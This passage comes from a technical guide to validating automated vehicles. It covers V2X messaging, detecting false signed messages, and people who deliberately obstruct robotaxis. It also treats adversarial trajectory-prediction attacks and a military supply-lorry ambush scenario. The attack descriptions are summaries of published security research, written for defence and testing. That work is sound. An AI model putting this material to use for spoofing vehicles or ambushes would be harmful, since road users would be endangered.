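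To tell these explanations apart, the developer can use sensor data to compare how often drivers cut in closely ahead of the automated vehicle and ahead of human-driven cars nearby. If close cut-ins rise by 20% ahead of both, traffic in general has become more aggressive. If they rise only ahead of the automated vehicle, people are treating it differently. The developer can then run old and new software on the same roads in the same weeks to find out whether the latest release is responsible. If the rise is the same with both versions, drivers have probably changed their behaviour towards the whole fleet, and the developer needs to revise its assumptions and its simulated drivers.

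No indicator covers every fault. A car can pass a school bus's extended stop arm at 5 mph without braking hard or coming close to anyone, so the developer also has to count broken traffic rules. A fall in hard braking can be a bad sign, because the vehicle may have started to react too late. Checking each indicator against past crashes helps the developer find and drop any that was no higher in the places and weeks where crashes happened.

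The developer should also decide in advance what level of an indicator will trigger a repair or a restriction. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first school-bus case three days before the first related citation, but the company took another five weeks to decide on a repair.

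## Using messages from other vehicles, and spotting false ones

An automated vehicle usually has to infer what other drivers intend from how they move. Vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X), radio messages between vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users, could replace some of this guessing. A car could transmit that it is about to change lanes, or report a cyclist that the automated vehicle's own sensors can't see. But most road users have no V2X radio, and a message can be late, out of date or false.

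### Types of message

The European standards body ETSI and the US engineering body SAE have defined largely parallel sets of messages.

| What the sender shares | ETSI message | SAE message | Example in a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own status | Cooperative awareness message | Basic safety message (J2735) | The approaching car's position, speed and heading |
| What its sensors detect | Collective perception message | Sensor data sharing message (J3224) | A motorcycle hidden behind that car |
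| What it intends to do | Manoeuvre coordination message | Manoeuvre sharing and coordination message (J3186) | The car's planned path for the next few seconds |
| A proposal or an answer | Manoeuvre coordination message | Manoeuvre sharing and coordination message (J3186) | A request for the car to slow down, and its reply |

In *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025) report that ETSI was still discussing how vehicles should share intentions through its manoeuvre message. In the meantime, ETSI had made the planned path an optional part of the status message, sent about once a second.

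Another SAE standard, J3216, classifies cooperation by how far it binds the parties. Vehicles may share their status, share their intentions, seek an agreement, or follow instructions from someone with authority over them. A planner has to respect these differences and not treat, for example, a car's announced plan to stay at 25 m/s as a promise.

### A merge arranged by radio

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues simulated a negotiation for motorway lane changes that would also suit merging from a slip road. Suppose an automated vehicle is on the slip road at 20 m/s, and a car in the lane it must join has announced that it will hold 25 m/s. The automated vehicle's planner calculates that this leaves no room to merge, but there would be room if the car slowed at 2 m/s² for one second and then held 23 m/s.

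The vehicle sends the car a request every 100 ms and gives up if it has no answer after 1 s. If the car accepts, the vehicle sends a confirmation every 100 ms until the merge is complete. The vehicle abandons the attempt if the merge takes more than 3 s longer than expected.

The vehicle must also be able to stop if the arrangement fails. At this speed it needs 60 m to stop, as calculated earlier for a contingency plan. It travels another 20 m while waiting a second for the answer, and 20 m more during the second it spends checking that the other car slows down. It therefore has to send the first request at least 100 m before the end of the slip road.

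Delay makes an announced plan less reliable. If a driver starts to accelerate at 2 m/s² just after the car announces a steady speed, the car will be 1 m ahead of its announced position a second later. If the next three one-second updates are lost, it could be 16 m ahead by the time the fourth arrives, enough to close a 15 m gap. The automated vehicle receiving the messages should therefore check when each one was sent and leave more room as it ages.

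Occasional losses do little harm to the negotiation itself. If the radio loses one message in five at random, the chance of losing all ten requests is about one in ten million. But losses often come in bursts, for example when a lorry blocks the signal, and all ten can fail together. The vehicle should therefore treat the lack of a reply as a refusal.

The car's software might also accept the request while its driver decides to accelerate. After one second of the agreed braking, the car should be 2 m/s slower but only 1 m behind where it would otherwise have been, so speed is a better check than position. If radar still shows 25 m/s, the automated vehicle should stay on the slip road.

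In the merging game described earlier, merging was worthwhile only if fewer than 20% of drivers held their speed. With V2X, the developer can measure how often cars that accept a request fail to slow down, and use that share instead of an estimate for all drivers.

### Measured benefits

In the simulations by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, sharing intentions raised the success rate of coordinated lane changes from 57% to 85% in lighter traffic and from 41% to 79% in denser traffic. In most failures, a vehicle abandoned the lane change or couldn't finish it in time because traffic moved unexpectedly.

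These gains are probably close to the most that sharing could achieve. The comparison method assumed that nearby vehicles would keep a constant speed, and a modern predictor should do better. The shared intentions were almost perfect because the program calculated them with the same rules that moved the simulated vehicles, so no driver changed their mind for reasons outside those rules.

There is less evidence from real roads. *Cooperative Robotics Reinforced by Collective Perception for Traffic Moderation* (2026) describes a four-hour trial in which a robot at a merging point used roadside cameras and V2X to watch for traffic it could not see directly. The system recorded 798 approaching vehicles, and messages from a V2X-equipped Volkswagen arrived at regular intervals despite the blocked view. This result is encouraging for the radio link, but a trial with one equipped car can't show whether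 V2X prevents crashes.

### Deployment in 2026

In November 2024, the US communications regulator adopted final rules that allow cellular V2X in cars and at the roadside without special waivers, according to ITS International's *C-V2X* (2025). The transport department plans nationwide V2X by 2036, though Fierce Network's *Will nationwide V2X gain traction in the U.S.?* quotes a consultant who wonders whether carmakers will join. In 2026, the industry body ITS America was still developing guidance for large-scale use.

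In Europe, Volkswagen made V2X standard on the 2020 Golf and later added it to its ID electric cars. Microwave Journal's *The Challenges and Opportunities with Implementing V2X* reported that a plan to fit it to all the group's cars seemed to have stalled. Other manufacturers were waiting for decisions on radio spectrum and for Euro NCAP, the safety-rating body, to award points for V2X. Volkswagen's radios use an older technology, DSRC, which US regulators proposed to phase out over two years, according to RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan*.

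In July 2024, China's industry ministry and four other government bodies chose 20 cities for pilots that connect cars, roadside equipment and cloud computing. The pilots were due to run until 2026. A city's selection is not evidence of how many of its cars have a working radio.

A developer can't count on other vehicles having a compatible radio. If one car in ten has one, both cars will be equipped in only 1% of merges that need two cars to cooperate. A pedestrian who deliberately blocks the road won't send a message either.

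### What a signature proves

V2X messages carry digital signatures, and the main standard for these is IEEE 1609.2. The sender signs each message with a secret key and attaches a certificate containing the matching public key. A trusted authority issues the certificate to equipment entitled to take part. The receiver can check that the certificate is valid and that nobody has altered the message.

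If a car always used the same certificate, anyone with a few receivers could track it around a city. Vehicles therefore use temporary certificates, called pseudonyms, and change them from time to time. These changes also make false messages harder to investigate, because a nearby vehicle can't easily connect a new pseudonym with the sender's earlier behaviour.

A valid signature shows that an authorised sender produced the message, but not that the message is true. If a car's satellite receiver places it in the wrong lane, the car will still send that position with a valid signature. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) defines a misbehaving sender as one that sends false or misleading messages with valid certificates, whether through a fault or on purpose.

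Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated what can happen when vehicles act on false messages from other vehicles. The simulation covered an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles. Of these, 374 were attackers and 150 were honest vehicles that adjusted their speed in response to messages. In one case, a stationary car reported that it was travelling at 46 m/s, and the car behind sped up and hit it two seconds later.

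In a simulation by Gaber and colleagues, false reports of speed and motion raised the number of collisions from 66 to 105. The other eight groups of attacks changed the total by between −6 and +10. Those smaller changes could be chance, because the study used a single traffic scenario with fixed random seeds. The simulation switched off a vehicle's normal safe-speed check while the vehicle was acting on messages, and it had no misbehaviour detection. Both help explain why there were 66 collisions even without attacks.

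### Checking messages in layers

Misbehaviour detection means looking for false content in properly signed messages. ETSI divides the checks into five classes, illustrated here with invented examples.

| What the vehicle compares the message with | Example of a failed check |
|---|---|
| Physical limits | A lorry reports a speed of 90 m/s |
| The sender's earlier messages | A car travelling at 25 m/s moves 40 m in 0.1 s instead of 2.5 m |
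| The map and other local knowledge | A car reports driving through a building |
| The vehicle's own sensors | Radar finds an empty lane where a message places a car |
| Other senders and other types of message | Two cars report that they are in the same place |

The first two checks are quick, but they use only the messages, so a false but self-consistent account can pass both. Pesé, Tabaddor and colleagues acknowledge in *CARdea* that their physical check may fail if a sender falsifies position, speed and acceleration consistently. The vehicle's own sensors offer a more independent check, but they can't confirm a report of a cyclist behind a wall, which is where V2X would be most useful. Comparing reports from several senders can help there if enough honest senders can detect the cyclist.

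When a vehicle finds a suspicious message, it can send a signed and encrypted report to a central misbehaviour authority, with the original message as evidence. The authority investigates and may have the sender's certificate revoked. ETSI does not treat reporting as a real-time process, and a vehicle may upload its reports later at a charging point or garage. Revocation can therefore protect other vehicles later, but the vehicle on the slip road has to decide for itself whether to trust the message.

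SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) sets out a similar reporting format for the United States. In Europe, ETSI notes that the certificate policy leaves the requirements for misbehaviour reporting to a later release. IRT SystemX, a French research institute, has worked with Renault's electric-car business on detecting attacks in a real car (*Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle*, 2025), but most published results still come from simulation.

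### Results on the VeReMi datasets

Researchers often compare detectors on VeReMi, a family of simulated V2X recordings in which the false messages are known. The original version (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018, *VeReMi*) had five kinds of false position. A 2020 extension added other kinds of false message and realistic sensor errors.

*VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) is the latest version. It has 15 types of attack, including false braking and reversed headings, and they are harder to detect than those in the 2020 version. It also uses different parts of the city for training and testing. Otherwise, a detector may learn where cars sending true messages usually drive on the test streets, and then do worse elsewhere.

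Many detectors learn from labelled examples of attacks, so good results may depend on having seen the same kind of attack before. Kalogiannis, Hussain and Papadimitratos (2026), in *PAMPOS*, avoided this by training only on honest traffic. Their model forecasts each sender's next movement and flags messages that differ too much from the forecast. They tested it on 19 types of attack. The best area under the curve was 0.98, meaning the model rated a false example as more suspicious than an honest one 98% of the time. But a safety case would need the result for the hardest attack.

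Missing data makes false messages harder to detect. Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, removed up to 20% of the values from VeReMi messages. With 20% missing at random, their detector had an F1 score of 0.88 for cars that kept reporting the same position and 0.86 for cars that reported random positions. It handled ordinary gaps better than a standard machine-learning method but was highly vulnerable when attackers used the gaps to hide false values. Good results with accidental gaps therefore don't show that a detector can cope with deliberate ones.

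Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues, in *Physics Joins AI*, combine a learned detector with physical rules and follow whichever is more confident when the two disagree. This seems a sensible way to limit the damage from an unfamiliar attack, though it won't help if the learned detector is confident but wrong. They note that their VeReMi data has only one message a second, so the information is often out of date before the next one arrives. Results could differ for cars that send ten a second.

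### False objects in shared perception

When vehicles share what their sensors detect, a dishonest sender can invent a car or leave out a real one. A common defence gives each sender a trust score based on how well its reports agree with other senders' reports. But a sender that reports 19 real cars and one invented car is right about 95% of the cars it reports, so its score may stay high.

*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called SABER, which keeps a separate score for each suspicious object and caps overall trust in the sender at the lowest score. The table compares SABER with MATE, an earlier method that pools the evidence, in simulated attacks where vehicles share lists of detected objects and the attacker falsifies one.

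| Attack | Attackers detected by MATE | Honest vehicles flagged by MATE | Attackers detected by SABER | Honest vehicles flagged by SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real object left out | 97% | 15% | 90% | 3% |
| False object added | 11% | 10% | 100% | 6% |

When vehicles shared the internal signals of their neural networks instead of lists, SABER detected 49% to 88% of single-object attackers and flagged fewer than 2% of honest vehicles. The lower detection rates came from a weaker attack that often failed to change what the receiver perceived.

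The table shows SABER's results after ten frames of attack, which take up to a second. A vehicle at 20 m/s travels up to 20 m in that time. Liu and colleagues warn that an attack lasting one or two frames may go undetected, and that it may be impossible to settle a dispute between the attacker and a single honest observer.

Defences that work well against familiar attacks can fail against a different kind. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) studied false data that slightly shifts a real car's apparent position instead of inventing or deleting a car. Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of these attacks. In a driving simulator, making a neighbouring car seem to drift into the lane caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios.

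Zhang and colleagues built a defence that detects 58–84% of such attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but they designed it with this attack in mind. They did not test SABER, but it mainly checks for missing and unmatched objects, so a small shift could well get past it too.

Comparing what vehicles report can also make an honest vehicle look untrustworthy. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes physical objects that some vehicles detect and others miss, depending on the angle. This disagreement led defences to flag or suppress an honest vehicle chosen by the attacker in up to 88% of scenarios. Ignoring the disputed area when scoring trust reduced the attack's success by 35–100%.

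### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose 1 vehicle in 1,000 sends false messages, and a detector flags 95% of those vehicles but also 1% of the others. Among 100,000 vehicles, 100 send false messages and 99,900 do not. The detector flags 95 of the first group and 999 of the second, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

The same detector would look far better on VeReMi NextGen, where 20% of vehicles are attackers and about 96% of its alarms would be correct. Datasets need many attacks to test detection properly, but having so many makes the share of correct alarms a misleading guide to ordinary traffic. The share of vehicles sending false messages could also be much higher than 1 in 1,000 in some places, especially in a war, where deception is routine.

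Pesé and colleagues report a detection rate of 95.35% and a false-alarm rate of 0.55% in simulation. If those rates applied per sender and 1 sender in 1,000 sent false messages, about 15% of alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%.

The meaning of a false-alarm rate also depends on whether the developer counts messages or senders. A rate of 1% per message is much worse than 1% per sender, because a car that sends ten messages a second would trigger a false alarm about every ten seconds.

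A second, independent check can help a great deal. If the vehicle flags a sender only when two such checks with these rates both raise an alarm, it will flag about 90 of the 100 dishonest senders and 10 of the honest ones. Real checks are seldom that independent, since one faulty satellite receiver can make a car fail several of them.

### Acting on a doubtful message

ETSI's reporting standard does not cover how a vehicle should react to a suspect message, so the developer has to decide. A reasonable rule is that an unconfirmed message may make the vehicle a little more cautious, but never less cautious. The vehicle might slow down when another car reports a hazard round a bend, but it should not pull out based on an unconfirmed report that the road is clear.

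Slowing slightly in response to an unconfirmed warning can shorten the stopping distance considerably if the warning is true. Suppose a vehicle at 25 m/s slows at 2 m/s² for one second while its sensors look for the reported hazard, then brakes at 4 m/s². It stops in 13 m less than if it had kept its speed during that second. If the warning was false, the vehicle has lost only 2 m/s. Braking hard straight away would put the vehicle behind at risk, and would let anyone with a valid certificate stop traffic by sending a false warning.

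Some uses of V2X need more trust than this. In a platoon, vehicles rely on each other's messages to follow closely. Ghiro and colleagues propose a procedure for safely breaking up the platoon when messages look false, after which each vehicle drives on its own. In the slip-road merge, the equivalent is to cancel the request and treat the car as if it had no radio.

The system designed by Pesé and colleagues discards suspicious messages and suspends communication with a sender if the problem persists. Discarding one message usually does little harm, but suspending the sender is riskier because most flagged senders may be honest, and one of them may be the only car that can see a hidden cyclist. It seems better to doubt the disputed report first and to suspend the sender only after its messages repeatedly fail different kinds of check.

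### Testing with absent, late and false messages

Most road users have no V2X radio, so the vehicle should meet its usual pass mark with V2X switched off. The developer can then repeat the same scenarios with faults in the messages.

| Messages | What to vary | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No messages at all, or a radio failure halfway through a merge | The usual pass mark, and a safe way out of the merge |
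| Late | Delays of 0.1 to 2 s, and messages that arrive out of order | Larger margins for older messages, and no reliance on a plan that the sensors contradict |
| False | Wrong speeds, positions and objects, from faulty and dishonest senders | No collision, and no hard braking on an unconfirmed message |
| True but unusual | Emergency stops and cars driving the wrong way | Warnings that still reach the planner |

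The last row matters because a detector trained on normal traffic may reject a true report of a rare event, and such reports can be the most valuable. The developer should compare results with the detector on and off to see whether it prevents more harm than it causes.

These tests need closed-loop simulation. Gaber and colleagues recorded a sequence in which a stationary car falsely reported that it was accelerating, and a second car began to move in response. The second car truthfully reported its own movement, which led a third car to accelerate. No detector could have found anything false in the message the third car received. Editing recorded messages, as VeReMi NextGen does, can't reproduce this chain of reactions.

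A specification from ETSI (2023) includes a generator of inconsistent messages, but its detector tests cover only the first two classes of check, physical limits and consistency over time. The developer has to add tests for checks that compare messages with the vehicle's sensor data and with messages from other senders.

The developer also needs a large sample of honest traffic to measure false alarms. Showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is no higher than 0.095% takes about 3,150 honest senders with no false alarms. The sample should include cars in tunnels and among tall buildings, where satellite positions are often wrong. For attacks, the developer should keep at least one type of false message hidden from everyone who builds or tunes the detector. If detection falls from 95% on familiar types to 13% on the hidden one, the safety case should use 13% for attacks nobody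 has anticipated.

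## Testing against people who interfere on purpose

Most road users don't try to make an automated vehicle fail, but a few do. They don't need a radio or any technical skill, because a vehicle that reliably stops for people and obstacles will also stop for someone who is deliberately blocking it.

### Cases on the road

In 2023 an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel placed traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars in San Francisco to protest against the city's use as a testing ground. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes a car that flashed its lights and stayed where it was. The group repeated the protest dozens of times over a few months, when Cruise had up to 300 cars on the streets at night and Waymo about 100. Waymo called the protests vandalism, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*,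 while Cruise told Fortune (2023) that they had little impact on its fleet.

Interference is more serious when the car has a passenger. In 2024 two men stood in front of a Waymo car in San Francisco and demanded the passenger's phone number, KQED reported. Waymo called such incidents "exceedingly rare" among its 100,000 weekly trips, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted with a new form* (Anchorage Daily News, 2024) describes a passenger whose robotaxi was followed by a car full of men. She didn't know how to change the route, so she couldn't avoid leading them to her home. In May 2026 two vandals attacked a stopped Waymo car with a passenger in the front seat and shattered its windscreen. For about ten minutes he couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic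 Debacle* (Barmann, 2026).

In July 2025, a group of 50 people interfered with many Waymo cars at once by ordering them to the same dead-end street and not taking the rides. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same*, reports that Waymo disabled rides until the next morning. Each person paid a $5 no-show fee, according to SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead End SF Street in Pranksters DDOS Attack* (2025), or $250 in total.

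People burned five Waymo cars during protests over immigration raids in Los Angeles on 8 June 2025, CBS News' *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles* reported. Waymo told Fortune (2025) that passengers had got out before the attacks, and it withdrew its cars from the area. It is unclear whether the crowd chose the cars because they were driverless.

The most persistent recent case is in Denver, where Waymo began service in September 2026. Police believe that one man has since thrown eggs at its cars about 30 times, after blocking them with his own car and traffic cones. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that the man's car belongs to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor, which suggests a possible motive.

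Averages are misleading here because one person can cause many incidents. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports that Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. Thirty incidents in roughly ten weeks is therefore less than one per million miles, but all of them happened in a 60-square-mile service area. If Denver accounted for 2% of the fleet's driving, its rate would be about 50 times the fleet average. Similarly, TIME reports that in 2024 prosecutors charged one man with slashing the tyres of 17 Waymo cars.

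### The yielding game

Pedestrians who want to save a few seconds could become a much more common problem. Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) summarises an argument he set out fully in a journal article printed in 2018. Pedestrians now usually give way to cars even when they have priority, because a driver may be drunk or distracted. If they know that an automated vehicle will always stop, they can step out whenever they like.

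Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022) express this as a simple game in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*. In each cell of the version below, the first number is the value to the pedestrian and the second is the value to the vehicle. A crash subtracts 1,000 from each value, which matches the threshold the paper calculates.

| | Vehicle yields | Vehicle drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 1, −1 | −1,000, −1,000 |
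| Pedestrian waits | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Waiting always has a payoff of −1 for the pedestrian. If the vehicle yields with probability p, crossing has an expected payoff of p − 1,000(1 − p), which exceeds −1 only when p is above 99.8%. A pedestrian facing human drivers who fail to stop once in 100 times should wait, because the expected payoff of crossing is about −9. If an automated vehicle fails to stop only once in 10,000 times, the expected payoff is about 0.9, so more people will step in front of it than in front of the less safe human drivers.

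The argument depends on the vehicle having enough room to brake, as Millard-Ball notes. A car with the 18 m stopping distance from 25 mph given earlier for the Zoox crash would still be travelling at about 20 mph when it hit someone who stepped out 10 m ahead. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that people must also be able to tell which cars are automated. That is fairly easy with today's robotaxis, whose sensors are conspicuous, but might not be with future private cars.

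Şahin and colleagues consider the basic game too narrow because it leaves out laws and social pressure. A penalty of 50 with a 5% chance of being caught lowers the value of crossing by 2.5, from 0.9 to −1.6, so the pedestrian should go back to waiting.

### What experiments have found

To test the idea, Şahin and colleagues had 36 people deliver pizzas across a busy street in virtual reality. A gap of about 3 s opened in the traffic, and participants could cross in front of the next vehicle or wait until the road was clear. The automated cars always yielded. Human drivers stopped only if the participant signalled to them, and then only half the time.

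Participants crossed in front of the automated car in 71.4% of trials and in front of the human driver in 57.4%. In 29.7% of the trials with human drivers, they crossed after the driver had agreed to stop, leaving only 27.7% in which they crossed without that assurance. Şahin and colleagues conclude that the difference came largely from the risk of a crash and not from automation itself, which supports Millard-Ball's reasoning. But nobody could get hurt, participants rated the realism as fairly low, and the payment offered varied by only €2.

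Other studies found more caution. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), over 90% of participants who crossed in front of a yielding vehicle waited until it had stopped or almost stopped. In *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*, people rated their willingness to cross in front of an automated vehicle at 4.96 on a marked crossing and 2.38 elsewhere. In *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020), most participants said they had crossed as usual. Several had been more careful because they couldn't see a driver, while others had taken more risks, such as crossing without looking at the car.

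These results are weaker evidence against Millard-Ball's argument than they seem. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) found that in 22 studies, or 71% of those it covered, the vehicle might either yield or drive on. Participants therefore had good reason to be careful, whereas his argument concerns a vehicle that people know will stop. Experiments are also too short to show what people learn over years with such vehicles. *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* gives some reason to expect behaviour to change, because the car's driving style affected how much its 30 participants trusted it, and trust was strongly correlated with how long they spent jaywalking.

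Field studies show that deliberate interference happens but provide little evidence of how often. In *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020) hid a car's driver so that the car appeared driverless, and filmed reactions that ranged from playful to aggressive. Before that, police in Chandler, Arizona, had recorded more than 20 incidents involving Waymo's test cars, according to Phoenix New Times' *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle*. People threw rocks and swerved towards the cars, and one pointed a gun. Neither source gives the number of ordinary encounters, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. The best evidence would be a count of how often people step out in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars at the same places, repeated as people get used to the robotaxis.

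### Remedies and their safety cost

In theory, a vehicle could discourage people from stepping out in front of it on purpose by not always stopping, but no safety case could defend this. With the values in the table, it would have to drive on at least once in every 500 times someone stepped out. Some of those people are children, or adults who haven't seen the vehicle, and the threat can't deter them. At that rate, the vehicle would hit about 20 of every 10,000 people who stepped out by mistake.

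Şahin and colleagues cite a milder proposal, in which the vehicle moves into a pedestrian's personal space without creating a serious risk of a crash. At a walking pace of 1.5 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 5 m/s², the vehicle needs about a metre to stop. The manoeuvre might persuade someone to move on, but the vehicle would hit anyone who tripped within that metre. A horn or a spoken message seems a better first step.

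Millard-Ball suggests fences, fewer crossings and stricter enforcement of jaywalking laws as ways to keep traffic moving. Fences and fewer crossings make walking routes longer for everyone, including people who never exploited the vehicles. Enforcement requires police to be present, but it does not require the vehicle to drive less safely, and in the pizza experiment signs of enforcement reduced jaywalking in front of both kinds of vehicle. Millard-Ball's alternative is to accept the change and give pedestrians more street space.

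Making vehicles harder to stop with cones also carries a safety risk. Ziwen Wan, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told KQED that developers make their software very conservative because a safety violation would be so serious. His work on open-source systems showed that ordinary objects could cause abrupt halts and swerves. Developers should fix those faults, but a car that learned to ignore suspicious cones might also drive into a real construction zone, as Waymo's cars have done. It is safer for the car to stop and a person to decide quickly whether the cone is genuine.

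### Movements chosen to mislead a predictor

A driver can also interfere by misleading the automated vehicle's predictions of their movement. Suppose a car in the next lane drifts 0.3 m towards the automated vehicle in half a second. A predictor that extends this motion will place the car more than a metre over the lane line three seconds later. If the automated vehicle brakes in response, a van behind may run into it, even though the other driver straightens up. Hiding a real lane change until the last moment could be more dangerous.

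In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) used a computer search to find small, physically plausible changes to a car's recorded track that would increase the forecast error as much as possible. Across three predictors and three datasets, the average error rose by more than 150%, so an error of 1 m would become more than 2.5 m. In their case studies, the wrong forecasts could lead the planner to make unsafe decisions.

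These figures probably overstate what a person could do on a real road, because an attacker would have to drive the chosen track precisely while everyone else was reacting. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) removed that difficulty in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-Induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*. They misled the predictor by using physical objects to disturb the lidar's measurements of another vehicle. The collision rate reached 63% in the worst of their tests on recorded data, and they also demonstrated the effect on a test car.

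One defence is to smooth the observed track before forecasting, though this may also delay the response to a real swerve. Another is to include misleading tracks in the predictor's training. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, which improved performance by 46% on misleading tracks but reduced it by 3% on normal ones. That seems worthwhile, but as with false radio messages, testers should keep at least one kind of trick hidden from the developers.

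Like tests of ordinary forecasts, these tests should include the planner and a following driver who can react. Safe gaps based on assumed limits to the other car's movement provide a backup, because a misleading movement within those limits may make the vehicle brake unnecessarily but shouldn't cause it to hit that car.

### Adding interference to a validation plan

Existing standards can leave nobody responsible for handling deliberate obstruction. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. On the security side, Hong mentions UN Regulation 155, which requires carmakers to have certified procedures for managing cybersecurity, and the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434. Putting a cone on a bonnet involves no hacking, so a safety team and a security team could each assume that the other was dealing with it. The plan should name someone responsible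 for each kind of interference.

| Who might do it | What they gain | Evidence of how often | Safe fallback to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian who steps out | A few seconds | Mostly from simulators | Stop without forcing the driver behind to brake dangerously |
| Protester or angry driver with cones | Attention, or harm to a competitor | Dozens of cases in San Francisco in 2023, about 30 in Denver in 2026 | Stop, alert a remote worker and send someone to clear the obstruction |
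| Person who blocks an occupied car | Power over the passenger | No public rate | Leave slowly if there is a clear way out, otherwise stay stopped and get help |
| Group that makes false bookings | Amusement | One well-known case, in July 2025 | Limit the number of cars sent to one street |
| Driver who makes misleading movements | Amusement or a gap in traffic | No public rate | Keep a safe gap and avoid braking harder than necessary |

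The developer shouldn't skip these tests even if it estimates that interference will be rare. The frequency can change within days if a video spreads, and the trouble in Denver began only once the service did. It is better to assume that each kind of interference will occur and require the vehicle to respond safely to it. Frequency estimates are still useful for deciding how many remote workers and recovery crews to employ.

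The fallback is hardest to design when the car is occupied. Staying still protects the people standing in front of the car but may leave the passenger in danger. A button that let the passenger force the car forward would endanger the people outside, and a frightened or malicious passenger could misuse it. Testers can have actors block the car from the front, from behind and from both ends. They should check that the car leaves at low speed when it has a clear way out, never pushes through people, and connects the passenger to someone who can act. If that person answers within 20 s in each of 60 independent trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that slower answers occur no more than about 5% of the time.

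Testers need to test the whole fleet against mass bookings. If only one car at a time can turn round at the end of a street and each takes a minute, 50 cars need 50 minutes to leave. With a limit of five cars on the street at once, it clears in five minutes. Testers should also check that the limit doesn't strand people who need a ride, for example after a concert.

### What still restrains people

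The law discourages some interference, but unevenly. San Francisco police arrested a man in 2025 over four alleged attacks on Waymo cars, and he faced felony charges. MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports another arrest in July 2026. In Denver, the district attorney's office said it did not believe a crime had been committed, because the eggs had caused no damage. Waymo disagrees because it had to take cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 for cleaning. Officials there were still looking for a legal way to stop the man.

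Camera footage helps only if somebody uses it. Denver police have photographs and video of the man, as well as his car's registration, but had not charged him by early December 2026. After the attack in May 2026, Waymo refused to give the passenger its recording, and Barmann reports that police could not seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wanted to press charges. Interfering also often costs too little to deter people, as with the $5 booking fee.

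Fear of injury is probably the strongest restraint on people around a moving vehicle. It explains why so many people in the experiments waited for the car to slow down, and it limits how late most people will step out. That restraint largely disappears once the vehicle has stopped. The men who demanded a passenger's phone number, for example, approached her car at a red light. Tests therefore need to continue after the vehicle has stopped safely, which is when many collision-avoidance tests end.

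## Judging whether the methods hold against an armed opponent

Unlike most pranksters and protesters, an armed opponent may accept injury, and may gain from destroying a vehicle, capturing its cargo or making it hurt the wrong people. An armed opponent is adaptive if it also studies the system and changes its behaviour to make the system fail.

Suppose an army buys a lorry with a motorway ADS and uses it to carry supplies, with nobody aboard, along a road that civilians use and enemy raiders can reach. A car overtakes the lorry, cuts in and brakes. This would almost certainly be bad driving on a motorway at home, but here it may be the start of an ambush. If so, the lorry does what the raiders want when it brakes to keep a safe gap.

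The lorry's road validation depends on seven assumptions about other people. Four of them fail outright against the raiders, and three only weaken.

### Assumptions that fail outright

Road validation assumes that road users' behaviour follows a fairly stable distribution. A developer who has recorded a million cut-ins can estimate how many will be dangerously sharp, because next month's drivers will mostly resemble last month's. But the raiders decide how to cut in after watching how the lorry responds. If new software handles one manoeuvre better, they will try another. Ordinary drivers may also learn to exploit a cautious vehicle, but they learn gradually and only want to save time.

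It also assumes that others want to avoid a collision. A planner depends on this whenever it merges into a gap that another driver has to widen. Raiders in a car probably do want to survive, but people steering a car full of explosives by radio want it to hit the lorry. The two cars may look the same until the last few seconds, so the planner can't rely on either to keep clear.

Automated road vehicles usually stop when their software can't determine what to do. On the supply road, a stationary lorry is an easy target and blocks the vehicles behind it. Driving on is also dangerous, because the figure in the road may be a child. The lorry could reverse to the last safe place or ask a remote operator for help, but the raiders may have parked a car behind it or jammed its radio. A developer therefore has to test several fallbacks and can't assume that any of them is safe in general.

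The remaining assumption in this group is that only chance brings a vehicle into the situations that expose its rare weaknesses. The failure of this assumption undermines the statistics of road validation the most, as the calculation below shows.

### Assumptions that only weaken

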